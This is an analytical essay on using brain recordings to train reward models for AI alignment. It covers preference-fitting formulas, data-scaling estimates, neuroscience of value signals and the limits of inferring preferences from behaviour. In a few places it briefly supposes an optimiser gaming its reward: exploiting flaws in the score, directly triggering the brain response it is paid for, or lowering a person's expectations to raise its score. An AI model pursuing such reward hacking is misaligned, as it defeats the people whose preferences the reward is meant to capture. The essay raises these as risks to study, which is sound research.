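A readout would then turn the predicted response into a score. The readout is a small extra network, often a single layer, that takes the large network's internal state and returns one number. It works only if that state contains the relevant information in a form a small network can use. In *LaBraM at Scale*, the best simple readout averaged 54% across 23 classification tasks, such as identifying sleep stages and emotions, while retraining a whole network for each task raised the best average to 59%.

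### Fitting the score to choices

The usual way to fit such a readout is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which developers also use to train chatbots on human judgements. If r(A) is the score of outcome A and r(B) the score of outcome B, the probability that the person chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If options A and B have equal scores, the probability that the person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and at three points it is 95%. Training adjusts the readout to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen over rejected) over all choices.

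For example, suppose the courier repeatedly chooses between two quiet routes that take 13 and 16 minutes, and picks the faster one three times in four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the scores, so each extra minute lowers a route's score by about 0.37. The courier then compares the 13-minute quiet route with the 10-minute route past the school, and picks the quiet one 13 times out of 14. Odds of 13 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 2.56, or about seven minutes. The quiet route is also three minutes slower, so avoiding the school must be worth ten minutes, which is the courier's true penalty.

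Fourteen choices are very few, however. If the courier had picked the school route twice instead of once, the estimated penalty would drop to 7.9. The new five-minute road past the school would then score 12.9, just under the quiet route's 13, and the van would take it.

The formula also assumes that people's choices are consistent. If the courier picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so the formula predicts that the courier will pick A over C nine times in ten, though real people may not. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a hundred points to every score changes nothing. The scores can therefore show that one plan is better than another, but not that both are terrible, unless the researchers included "do nothing" among the options.

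This arithmetic recovered the penalty from the courier's choices alone, so the brain recordings are useful only if they add information that the choices don't. They would most plausibly help with scoring outcomes the courier has never chosen between. If the courier's brain responds to a hospice the way it responds to a school, a readout fitted to choices about schools might give a sensible score to a road past a hospice. That depends on what the network learned from the recordings.

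Passing the finished score to an optimiser is technically the easiest step. It relies on the score staying accurate for whatever the optimiser finds, and a powerful optimiser tends to find cases where the score is inaccurate.

### Three jobs for a recording

In his 2018 essay *WBE and DRL* (whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning), Gwern Branwen describes another way to use brain data, which falls between copying a brain and training a network from scratch. He credits the idea to a Reddit commenter called starspawn0. Developers would still use ordinary deep learning, but they would add brain recordings from many people as an extra source of guidance.

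One suggestion in Gwern's essay is to use brain activity as the reward itself. A person watches the system act, and the system learns to do whatever produces the right response in the person's brain. Gwern thinks this could be especially useful for things people find hard to label explicitly, such as moral judgements or feelings of safety and fairness. But the person has to be there to react, which limits how many plans the system can compare. If the courier needed five seconds to react to each plan, a million plans would take 58 days without sleep, and an optimiser might compare far more. The optimiser would also earn reward by learning to trigger the brain response directly.

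Researchers could avoid the wait by using the recordings as labels. They would show the courier a few thousand outcomes, convert each brain response into a number, and train a reward model to predict that number from a description of the outcome. After that, they would no longer need to record the courier. They would have to calibrate the method for converting responses into numbers against choices or ratings. If the method scores surprise as dislike, the reward model will learn to penalise surprises.

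The essay's other main suggestion is to use recordings as an extra training target. A network keeps its ordinary job, such as classifying images, but training also penalises it when its internal activity differs from that of people looking at the same images. In one version, the researchers show a set of images to many people, train a network to match one person's recordings, then another's, and so on, in the hope that it picks up whatever the brains have in common. Applied to preferences, the network's ordinary job would be to predict choices, and it would minimise

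total loss = choice loss + λ × brain mismatch

where λ sets how much the brain data counts. At λ = 0, this is an ordinary reward model.

This third use is the safest because λ limits how far a misleading recording can distort the score, and researchers can use held-out choices to check whether the brain data helped. It is also close to what Thiergart and davidad wanted to try with fMRI.

Gwern was surprised that EEG could improve image or music classification at all, and suspected that using more ordinary data would usually work better. His aim, unlike the 2023 post's, was to capture what human brains share, so that networks would learn faster and generalise more like people. He says the approach wouldn't copy any specific brain. A network could become more human-like in this sense without representing what any particular person wants.

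### How many hours in the scanner?

The 2023 post's 7-billion-parameter network needs 140 billion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That is about 39,000 hours of recording at one token per millisecond, but other ways of counting tokens are just as defensible. If the whole scanner yields 20 tokens a second, the recording takes 7 billion seconds, or about 220 years. If each of 300 sensors yields 20 tokens a second, the total rate is 6,000 a second and the recording takes about 6,500 hours, which one person could complete in four and a half years at four hours a day.

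The 6,500-hour figure is too low because it treats the 300 sensors as independent. The magnetic field from one active patch of brain reaches many sensors, so neighbouring ones record much of the same activity. If the 300 sensors carried only 60 independent signals, the requirement would be about 32,000 hours, or 22 years at four hours a day.

The largest datasets already exceed some of these figures in hours. The biggest collection in *LaBraM at Scale* contains 79,910 hours of EEG. But at one token per electrode per second, that is only about 9 billion tokens, and 140 billion would take about 1.2 million hours. The contents are also a problem, because very little of the EEG can have been recorded while someone was comparing outcomes. More than a third of the hours come from patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and more than a quarter come from the archive of one hospital.

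Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, used 1,750 hours of recordings from electrodes implanted in more than 30 monkeys and people, mostly during reaching and grasping. Willeke and colleagues have by far the most tokens because they imaged more than 2.3 million individual neurons across 73 mice and counted each measurement of each neuron as a token.

| Project | Tokens | Network size under the 20-token rule | What happened to larger networks |
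|---|---|---|---|
| *LaBraM at Scale*, largest collection | About 9 billion | 450 million parameters | Results improved up to 369 million, the largest tried on this collection |
| Ye and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 million | 350 million did better than 45 million |
| Willeke and colleagues | Over 150 billion | 7.5 billion | Little gain beyond 80 million |

The rule can underestimate or overestimate the useful network size. Ye and colleagues benefited from a network seven times larger than it recommends, perhaps partly because they went through their data many times, while the rule assumes about one pass. By the rule, Willeke and colleagues had enough tokens for a network bigger than the one in the 2023 post, but a network about a hundredth of that size did nearly as well as anything larger. Their tokens must contain a lot of redundant information. Different neurons in the mouse brain carry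 some of the same information, and the films may have been too similar for a large network to learn anything more from them.

The calculation is less discouraging than it looks, because nobody has shown that a preference model needs 7 billion parameters. Under the same rule, a model with 80 million parameters would need 1.6 billion tokens, which 300 fully independent sensors would supply in 74 hours and 60 independent signals in about 370 hours. Starting from a language model already trained on text, as Negi did, should reduce the requirement further. The network would already represent what a school is, for example, and the recordings would only have to add how people respond to one. The main constraint is probably the variety of what people experience in the scanner.

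### Does more data keep helping?

More recording data usually improves these models, but by less and less. Going from 8 recording sessions to 323 raised the forecasting correlation of a small *OmniMouse* network from 0.18 to 0.22. Its score for reading the mouse's behaviour from neural activity rose more, from 0.59 to 0.69. For *iBrain* (2026), which combines several kinds of recording from implanted electrodes, going from 500 hours of data to 7,160 raised scores on two standard movement tests from 0.882 to 0.914 and from 0.887 to 0.903. The gains shrank after 2,000 hours. One possible explanation given in the paper is that more hours from the same people and sessions add little new information.

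Small networks can even get worse with more data. The smallest one in *LaBraM at Scale* did best when trained on 20% of the largest collection and lost a percentage point when trained on all of it. From a dozen such results, the paper estimates that more data stops helping at about 22,000 hours for a network of 5.8 million parameters and 40,000 hours for one of 46 million. On that curve, a network twice the size can use only about 22% more data, whereas the text rule would double the amount. Extending the curve to 7 billion parameters gives roughly 175,000 hours, about twice the largest collection. This estimate is hardly better than a guess, because the curve is based on two network sizes and runs with more data also trained for more steps.

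The benefit of larger networks is less clear. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 EEG networks on 57 tasks and found no consistent advantage for larger ones. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that larger ones tended to rank higher. Published networks differ in design and training data as well as size, so comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of size. Both groups agree that more recordings, or more varied ones, help.

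The most worrying result for the 2023 post is that a network can get better at predicting brain activity while getting worse at other tasks. Between two checkpoints of one training run in *LaBraM at Scale*, the network's loss on predicting hidden EEG fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average on the 23 tasks dropped from 59.05% to 57.07%. Something similar happened in a run on different data, where performance fell on 16 of the 23 tasks. A team that judged progress by prediction alone could therefore make its network less useful without noticing. Using recordings from 139 mice, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) found in *BrainWideBench* that training on many animals helped with new ones, but how much it helped depended strongly on whether the training objective resembled the eventual task. A reward model's task is to score outcomes, which doesn't much resemble filling in missing brain signals.

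### Other people's brains

No one will spend decades in a scanner, so a large network would have to learn from many people and then adapt to one. It would also have to adapt to changes in that person's recordings over time. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* describes recordings from electrodes in the movement areas of six monkeys' brains, over periods of roughly 30 to 100 days. The monkeys performed the tasks as before, but the electrodes picked up different neurons over time, and a decoder fitted on one day became less accurate on later ones. MEG sensors sit outside the head, so they don't lose track of individual neurons in this way, but the head sits differently in the helmet at every visit.

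Ye and colleagues tested how much recordings from other brains help a network decode one monkey's movements. They started with 1.5 hours of recordings from that monkey. Adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys made no difference to how well the network decoded the movements, while adding 200 hours from the same monkey helped slightly. Across their wider set of tests, pretraining on other subjects did help, but mainly when the new subject had supplied less than about 1.5 hours of data.

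Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, are more encouraging about pooling. They tested networks on people who had contributed no training data, and concluded that the number of people was the main limit. For imagined movements, about two minutes of recording per person was enough when there were many people. They also mention an image-decoding study that instead favored collecting more data from each person.

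Truong, Kokate and Delorme (2026) propose an explanation for the conflict in *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment*. They trained networks on EEG from up to 1,863 people watching the same short animated film, then tested them on new viewers. Adding people helped only above about 50, and the image study had at most 48 in any one dataset. Given two seconds of a new viewer's EEG, the best network picked the right moment of the film from 101 options about 8% of the time, eight times as often as chance. Results were still improving at the largest number of people.

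The same network did no better than chance on a second film, however many people's recordings it had trained on. It had learned something general, because a simple readout refitted on the second film worked fairly well, but the refitting needed recordings of people watching that film. An optimiser considering an outcome that nobody has experienced would have no such recordings, so it would have to rely on a reward model that had not been refitted.

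The tasks in these studies also suit pooling data across people unusually well. Sleep stages look much the same in everyone, and people watching a film all see the same images. A preference model also has to capture how people differ. Two couriers may both notice the school and have similar brain responses to it, but one slows down while the other takes the longer road.

Pooled recordings might still teach a network how brains in general represent liking and disliking, and a few hours of recordings from the courier could then teach it what is specific to the courier's brain. An example from Ye and colleagues shows why those hours are unavoidable. An electrode picks up two noisy neurons, one that fires when the animal moves left and one that fires when it moves right, and no amount of data from other animals will show which is which. If the courier's recordings contained one signal for approval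 and another for aversion, the same problem would arise, and mixing them up would reverse the score.

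## What have experiments on reading preferences from the brain found?

To score routes for the courier, a readout must measure brain activity that rises and falls with how much the courier wants each route. Neuroscientists have often found activity that rises when something good happens, but it can reflect four different things.

Suppose the courier thinks about stopping at a bakery after work. Wanting is the pull towards the bakery, and liking is the pleasure of eating the bun. Predicted value is how good the courier expects the bun to be, and prediction error is how much better or worse it turns out to be than expected. Wanting and liking usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Rats that have lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve beside a full bowl, yet they still lick their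 lips when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths.

Prediction error would make the worst training label. If the courier rates the bun 8 out of 10, the error is +2 when the courier expected a 6 and −2 when the courier expected a 10. A reward model trained on those errors would score the same bun as good one day and bad the next, and an optimiser could raise its score by lowering the courier's expectations.

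People also have preferences about things they never experience. The courier wants the nurse who works nights to sleep undisturbed, but won't be there to see it, so a recording of the courier's pleasure would miss this preference.

### Neurons that track value

The clearest value signals come from electrode recordings in animals' brains. In the standard experiment, a monkey chooses between two juices in amounts that vary from trial to trial. If it picks one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to that monkey. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The first group tracks the value of one of the offers, the second tracks the value of the offer the monkey chose, and the third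 tracks only which juice it chose. Activity in the first group reflects predicted value. It is the same whether the juice appears on the left or the right, so it doesn't simply reflect a planned movement.

Interfering with this region changes choices. The same paper reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers while leaving the value of each offer intact. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020) found matching groups of neurons in mice. When the researchers used light to switch the area off, the relative values of the juices changed erratically and the choices became more variable.

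Offering two goods together allows a stricter test of whether a neuron tracks preference. A monkey might like a lot of one drink with a little of another just as much as more even amounts of both. Economists call a set of equally preferred combinations an indifference curve. A neuron that tracks preference should fire at the same rate for every combination on one curve, and at a different rate for combinations on a better curve. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* reports signals that fit this pattern, from recordings of 694 monkey neurons, 441 of which responded to the task.

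All of these experiments work out an animal's values from its choices and then look for neurons that match, so researchers would learn nothing from a perfect match that they hadn't already learned from the choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* discusses this circularity and argues that recording neurons can avoid it. Once researchers know that a group of neurons reliably matches choices, they can use it as a separate measure of value. If one of the courier's choices then didn't match the neurons, that choice might have been a mistake. This is probably the best reason to collect recordings, but it depends on the neurons still tracking value when the choices can't be used to check them.

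Preferences also change within a single session. *Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior* describes neurons deep in rats' brains whose response to a reward changed as the animals became sated. Preference estimates from these neurons agreed well with the rats' choices, including the point at which the rats were indifferent between two rewards. Because the neurons responded to rewards just received, their signal is closer to liking or prediction error than to predicted value. A reward model needs more permanent preferences than these, since a person scanned while hungry would show a stronger preference for food than usual.

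Even a good value signal is hard to convert into a score, because the signal depends on what else is on offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the neurons that track offers adjust to the range of values available, so the same increase in value produces a smaller increase in firing when the range is wide. For example, a neuron might fire 20 times a second for the best offer in a session and not at all when nothing is offered. One drop of juice would then produce 10 spikes a second if the best offer is 2 drops, but it would take 5 drops to produce the same rate if the best offer is 10.

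Changing the range didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage in the brain must correct for the adjustment. A reward model would need to make the same correction. Without it, a model trained on several sessions would give the same score to the middling option in a wonderful set and the middling option in a terrible set.

Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that when they changed the context, neurons that had tracked one good became associated with a different one. The neurons kept the same general role in the decision, so a decoder could perhaps rely on the roles. But a decoder trained to treat a certain neuron as tracking grape juice would be wrong once the goods on offer changed. This is a problem for using such a decoder to guide an optimiser, because an optimiser is built to come up with new options.

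### Value signals in people

Most of the human evidence comes from fMRI, because surgeons don't implant electrodes in healthy people just to study their preferences. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 206 fMRI studies, Bartra, McGuire and Kable found that activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rose with value both when people were deciding and when they received something. A scan of these regions therefore can't easily separate the value people predict from the value of what they get. Other regions, such as the anterior insula, responded to both very good and very bad things, so a readout that relied on them could confuse the two.

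*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* applied the indifference-curve test to people in an fMRI scanner, using bundles of two milkshakes. Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex changed when a bundle was better, but not when it was different but equally good. When people said how much they would bid for the bundles rather than choosing between them, the activity appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and dorsal striatum instead. The bids agreed with the choices, so the preference was apparently the same, but a readout trained on one kind of question might fail on the other.

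People in these experiments usually choose or bid while being scanned, so researchers could learn their preferences from their answers without using the scan. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) instead recorded fMRI responses while people only looked at snack foods, then used those responses to predict what they would later choose. They also made predictions for foods and people that hadn't been used to fit the model, and concluded that the method was feasible.

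This experiment is the closest match to what the 2023 post needs, because it treats a preference as something researchers can detect in a person who isn't deciding anything. It most plausibly measures predicted value. But researchers still needed real choices to fit the model, and all the options were snacks. Choosing between two ways of running a hospital takes more reflection than choosing between a crisp and a biscuit, and the brain is unlikely to produce a ready-made value for each hospital option at first glance.

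### Recordings compared with ratings and choices

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, directly compared brain activity with what people say and do. They scanned 30 people with fMRI while showing each of them 36 real appeals for documentary films from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Participants looked at each appeal for eight seconds, then had four seconds to say whether they would fund it. One decision, picked at random, counted for real, with $5 at stake. The researchers used brain activity from before the choice, which should reflect wanting or predicted value. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each project. The researchers waited to see which projects reached their goals online, then repeated the study with 32 more people and another 36 projects.

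In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) reanalysed data from the crowdfunding work and from a study of people watching videos. This time they tried to predict the choices of new online groups, with 2,956 people for the crowdfunding projects and 992 for the videos.

| Study | What the researchers tried to predict | Ratings or choices alone | Brain activity alone | Both |
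|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | Each participant's own decisions | 86.4% correct | 57.8% correct | 85.7% correct |
| Same study | Whether a project reached its goal | 52.9% correct | 59.1% correct | 56.5% correct |
| Same study, replication | Whether a project reached its goal | 55.8% correct | 61.1% correct | 59.3% correct |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2025 | Crowdfunding choices of the online group | 10% of variation explained | 25% | 31% |
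| Same study | Video choices of the online group | 0.5% of variation explained | 22% | 23% |

The first row matters most for the courier. Brain activity predicted people's own decisions slightly better than chance, and adding it to their ratings didn't improve the predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because people gave them after deciding and may have adjusted them to match. But the ratings predicted decisions so much better than brain activity did that it would take a lot of adjusting to explain the gap.

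A smaller comparison gave the same result without that problem. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* describes a study in which people saw faces in an fMRI scanner and later made choices at a speed-dating event. Their stated impressions predicted whom they chose, but activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not, either alone or alongside the stated impressions.

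Brain activity seems to forecast crowdfunding outcomes better than people's own choices, which hardly predicted which projects would succeed. The difference is small, though. With 36 projects, the brain model's 59.1% accuracy amounts to about 21 correct forecasts, and the 52.9% accuracy of the model based on choices amounts to about 19. In the replication, 22 of the 36 projects failed to reach their goals, so guessing "fail" every time would have matched the brain model's accuracy of 61.1%. The paper compares its models with 50% accuracy. It describes balancing the numbers of yes and no answers when predicting individual decisions, but doesn't describe balancing successes and failures when predicting project outcomes.

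The type of picture attached to each appeal also strongly predicted whether it was funded. In the main study, 83% of projects with a picture of a face succeeded, compared with 17% with a place and 50% with text. There were 12 projects of each type, so someone who guessed "succeed" for faces and "fail" for places, and tossed a coin for text, would be right about 26 times out of 36, or 72%. A model using activity from the whole brain was right 67% of the time. Nobody could have known the picture rule beforehand, and the link between funding and activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, held up when the researchers controlled for picture type. But a sample in which such a crude rule works this well is too small to settle much.

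The 2025 paper uses more people and offers an explanation for why brain activity might beat choices at this task. It splits the value of an option into two parts:

value to one person = value shared by most people + value particular to that person

A person's choice reflects a part shared with other people and a personal part, which is noise to anyone predicting what strangers will do. On this explanation, activity in the nucleus accumbens comes early in a decision and mostly reflects the shared part, while later activity in the medial prefrontal cortex brings in the person's own memories and circumstances. In both experiments, responses to the same items were more similar across people in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex.

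If this is right, choices should forecast well when the people in the scanner resemble the people online. In the crowdfunding experiment, they did. For the quarter of the online group most like the scanned participants, the participants' choices explained 19% of the variation, brain activity 21%, and both together 36%. This is the best evidence here that brain recordings can improve a forecast based on choices. For the least similar quarter, choices explained only 8%, while brain activity explained 23%. The video experiment fits less well, because choices explained almost nothing even for the most similar quarter.

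The scans came from earlier studies, however, so this isn't an independent replication. The online crowdfunding group's choices also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the Kickstarter outcomes. The same kind of brain activity therefore forecast two nearly unrelated outcomes, which makes it harder to say what that activity reflects.

Even if the explanation is right, it is a problem for a reward model of one person, because the most useful signal leaves out most of what distinguishes the courier from everyone else. The part that people share is an early emotional response, such as attraction to a good thumbnail. An AI system that maximised that response would probably resemble a video feed more than a wise adviser, so the response also seems a poor target for aligning AI with people in general.

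EEG has produced a similar result. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* recorded people watching entrepreneurs' pitches and measured how a slow brain rhythm differed between the left and right sides of the forehead. Researchers often treat this difference as a sign of approach or withdrawal. On average, it had a correlation of 0.66 with the money raised, against 0.46 for the viewers' predictions of who would get a deal. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 14 pitches. The 95% ranges are therefore wide, about 0.2 to 0.9 for the brain signal and −0.1 to 0.8 for the predictions, so the gap between the two could easily be chance. The viewers were also predicting investors' decisions, so neither measure shows what the viewers themselves wanted.

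### Why perception is easier to decode

The 2023 post cited the reconstruction of images and speech from MEG as encouraging, and those results have since improved. Défossez and colleagues at Meta reported in 2023 that a network could use three seconds of MEG to pick the speech segment a person was hearing from more than 1,000 options, with about 41% accuracy. In 2025 another Meta team, Lévy and colleagues, decoded sentences that 35 volunteers were typing. The decoder got about 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG, compared with 67% with EEG. Its wrong guesses tended to be keys near the right one, which suggests that it relied heavily on finger movements.

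Calculating how much information each prediction carries puts these results on the same scale as the crowdfunding ones. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking correctly from 1,000 speech segments 41% of the time carries at least 3 bits. Predicting a funding decision from brain activity with 57.8% accuracy carries about 0.018 bits. The participants' own ratings, at 86.4% accuracy, carry about 0.43 bits, or 24 times as much as their brain activity. Some of the difference between speech and funding comes from the methods, since the speech study used a large network on MEG and the funding study used a simple model on fMRI. But a better method would have to get more than a hundred times as much information about each funding decision to match the speech result.

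This difference arises because researchers in a speech experiment know what sound the person heard at every moment, so they can give the network a precise target and check its output. Nobody has an equivalent record of what a person wanted. Researchers have to use ratings or choices instead, which are the measures that brain recordings are supposed to improve on.

Accurate decoding of perception can be mistaken for decoding of preferences. If nearly everyone in a study likes cake, a network that detects cake from activity in the visual cortex will predict liking very well without using any information about liking, but it will fail on the one participant who dislikes cake. A convincing experiment would show the same things to people who disagree about them and test whether the network can distinguish those who like them from those who don't. A reward model should pass this test as well as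 the one in the studies with indifference curves, which change what someone sees while keeping the preference fixed.

### Training machines on brain signals

The oldest way to train a machine on brain activity uses error-related potentials, which are characteristic changes in people's EEG within about half a second of seeing a machine make an obvious mistake. Iturrate and colleagues (2015) had twelve volunteers watch a cursor or a robot arm move towards a target that only the volunteer knew. A program classified each brain response as "error" or "no error" and used the result as a reward. The device gradually learned to reach the target without the volunteer steering it.

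This works even with a poor classifier. If it is right 75% of the time, correct moves receive approval three times as often as incorrect ones, and a majority vote over nine viewings of the same move is right about 95% of the time. But an optimiser that makes a plan for a whole company can't carry it out nine times to see how people react. The signal is also a kind of prediction error, so it shows that a move was wrong for a goal the person already had in mind, but not whether the goal was any good. For people who can press a button, the recording adds little except speed, though it could matter a lot to someone who is paralysed.

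Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG to train a language model. They took existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, and paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones. A decoder built on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, had to give the positive sentence in each pair a higher score. It was right for 79.3% of pairs using the text alone and 82.9% using both text and EEG. When they replaced the EEG with random noise, accuracy fell to 75.4%.

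They then used the decoder's scores to train a smaller model to write positive film reviews. It did about as well as models trained on human ratings or on scores from the text-only decoder. So the EEG made the decoder slightly more accurate but made little difference to the finished model. After training on the largest set of scores, the model often turned hostile openings into praise.

The main problem is that the experiment doesn't involve the readers' own preferences. The "preferred" sentence in each pair was the one other people had labelled as more positive, and the readers' task was to identify the sentiment. Someone who dislikes family films can still recognise praise for one. The decoder therefore learned to detect the sentiment a sentence expresses, which is closer to what a reader perceives than to what they want.

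The random noise is also a weak comparison, because it shows that the EEG contains something useful but not what. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) reports that language models trained only on text can predict activity in the part of the brain that processes speech sounds, because longer written words usually have more sounds. When Toneva's group removed the information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict that activity. Something similar could explain the film-review result. The EEG features came from the time each reader's eyes spent on each word, so they might reflect how long or difficult the words were. A better control would be to give the decoder real EEG from the same reader, but from a different sentence with words of similar length.

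Toneva noticed the problem when studying speech because neuroscientists understand the auditory cortex fairly well. They understand much less about how the brain represents honesty or fairness, so a similar coincidence could easily go unnoticed in a model of preferences.

Toneva's group also works on brain-tuning, which means further training an existing language model to match brain recordings of people doing natural activities, such as listening to an audiobook. According to Toneva, brain-tuned models better predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, and word length does not fully explain the improvement. This suggests that what a model learns from some brains carries over to others, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to pool recordings. But the work concerns how people process speech and language, rather than their preferences.

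The project that tried to improve language models' moral reasoning with fMRI comes closer to studying preferences. It used old recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral each action was from 1 to 4. The team trained four language models both to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions and to answer common-sense moral questions, then compared them with the same models trained only on the questions. The team found no consistent improvement after about 450 training runs. The best result was a gain of 2.5% on the ordinary questions and 1% on the harder ones, which was within the margin of error.

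This failure is weak evidence that brain data can't help, because the training didn't make the models' internal activity any more similar to the brain recordings. The recordings might contain nothing useful about morality, or they might contain something useful that the training failed to get into the models. A success would also have left open whether brain data can teach models people's preferences, because a moral judgement isn't the same as a preference. For example, people can judge that a lie is wrong and still want to tell it.

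Davidad and Thiergart's project would have used new scans instead of old ones, which might have shown whether better recordings make a difference, but it was still short of funding at its last update. A simpler experiment would be enough for the courier. Researchers would train one reward model on choices alone and another on choices and brain recordings, then test both on a kind of place that appeared in neither set of training data, such as a hospice.

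## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes and habits?

Suppose the hospice experiment showed that brain recordings made a reward model better at predicting which roads the courier would take. The employer still wouldn't know whether the courier wanted to take them. If the courier drove from B straight to the clinic out of habit, a model trained to match that habit would score that road as the better one, even though it is slow.

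A commenter under the 2023 post argued that preference and reward are not well defined for humans, so forcing human data into that form would probably produce something that scores well but that people would hate. The commenter preferred exact uploads. These avoid the problem because an upload could sort out its own habits and mistakes later, as the original person might have.

Whoever builds a reward model has to separate preferences from mistakes and habits first, because the optimiser will pursue whatever the model rewards. The objection also applies to much alignment work that doesn't use brain data. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), alignment theory and practice mostly define values as preferences, often calling them reward or utility.

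### Three explanations for eating cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the objection a precise form. They treat a person's behaviour as a policy π, which a planner p produces from a reward function R:

p(R) = π

The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into actions, and it includes biases and failures of self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict the person perfectly. The observer still can't work out the reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs that same policy.

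For example, suppose someone eats cake whenever there is cake. At least three pairs fit, which are everyday versions of pairs in the paper.

| Explanation | Reward for eating cake | Reward for declining | Planner | What an optimiser serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest score | Supply cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest score | Keep cake away |
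| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the scores | Nothing in particular |

Neither watching people nor asking them would expose a perfectly anti-rational cake hater, absurd as such a person sounds. What people say is part of their behavior, so someone who always acts against their own preferences would praise the cake as well as eat it.

The possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. If the worst possible loss is 100 points, any plan the system picks loses at least 50 under some reward function, and we can't rule that function out from the person's behaviour.

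### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. The three cake explanations are hardly longer than the policy. For the cake lover, for example, the reward function is "1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else", and the planner is "pick the highest score".

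A friend's explanation would be longer, because it would have to include how strongly each bias affects this person. In one experiment that the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need measurements of this kind for every bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation must be longer. They support this partly by pointing out that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

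If the conjecture is right, preferring simplicity makes things worse. Under the usual rule, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability. If a friend's explanation were 1,000 bits longer than the cake lover's, the odds against it would start at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. No observation could improve those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Every explanation, including the friend's, also has a reversed twin, in which all the scores are multiplied by −1 and the planner pursues low scores instead of high ones. The twin produces the same behaviour, whether or not the conjecture is true. It might need five more bits, which would make it 32 times less likely, but those five bits depend on the programming language and aren't evidence about the person. Somebody could design a language in which the friend's explanation is the shortest of all, but they would need to know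 the right explanation already.

To tell preferences apart from mistakes and habits, we have to assume something about people that their behaviour can't confirm. *Normative assumptions* uses the term in its title to mean assumptions that distinguish between planner–reward pairs that produce the same policy. One example is "stated regret is accurate". If the cake eater says "I shouldn't have had that", then under this assumption eating the cake was a mistake. But people also express regret to be polite, so the assumption needs exceptions, and each exception is a further assumption.

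### Rational people are ambiguous too

Even a courier who never made mistakes could leave an observer with several possible scoring rules. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function make no difference to various kinds of data. Doubling every score is one, and it is harmless when the model serves only one person. Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ to each place and adds

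γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from place s to place s′, where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A route gains Φ when it reaches a place and loses it again on leaving.

Suppose a faulty scoring rule gives junction C in the courier's town a bonus of 5 points, ignoring the discount. The penalty for each road into C then falls by 5 points, and the penalty for the road out rises by 5. All five routes to the clinic keep their old totals, so the faulty rule matches the courier's own rule on every delivery. Then a colleague offers to meet the van and collect the parcel at either B or C. The best route to B has a penalty of 6 points under the courier's own rule, and the best route to C has a penalty of 10. The faulty rule lowers the penalty for C to 5 and leaves B at 6, so it sends the van to C.

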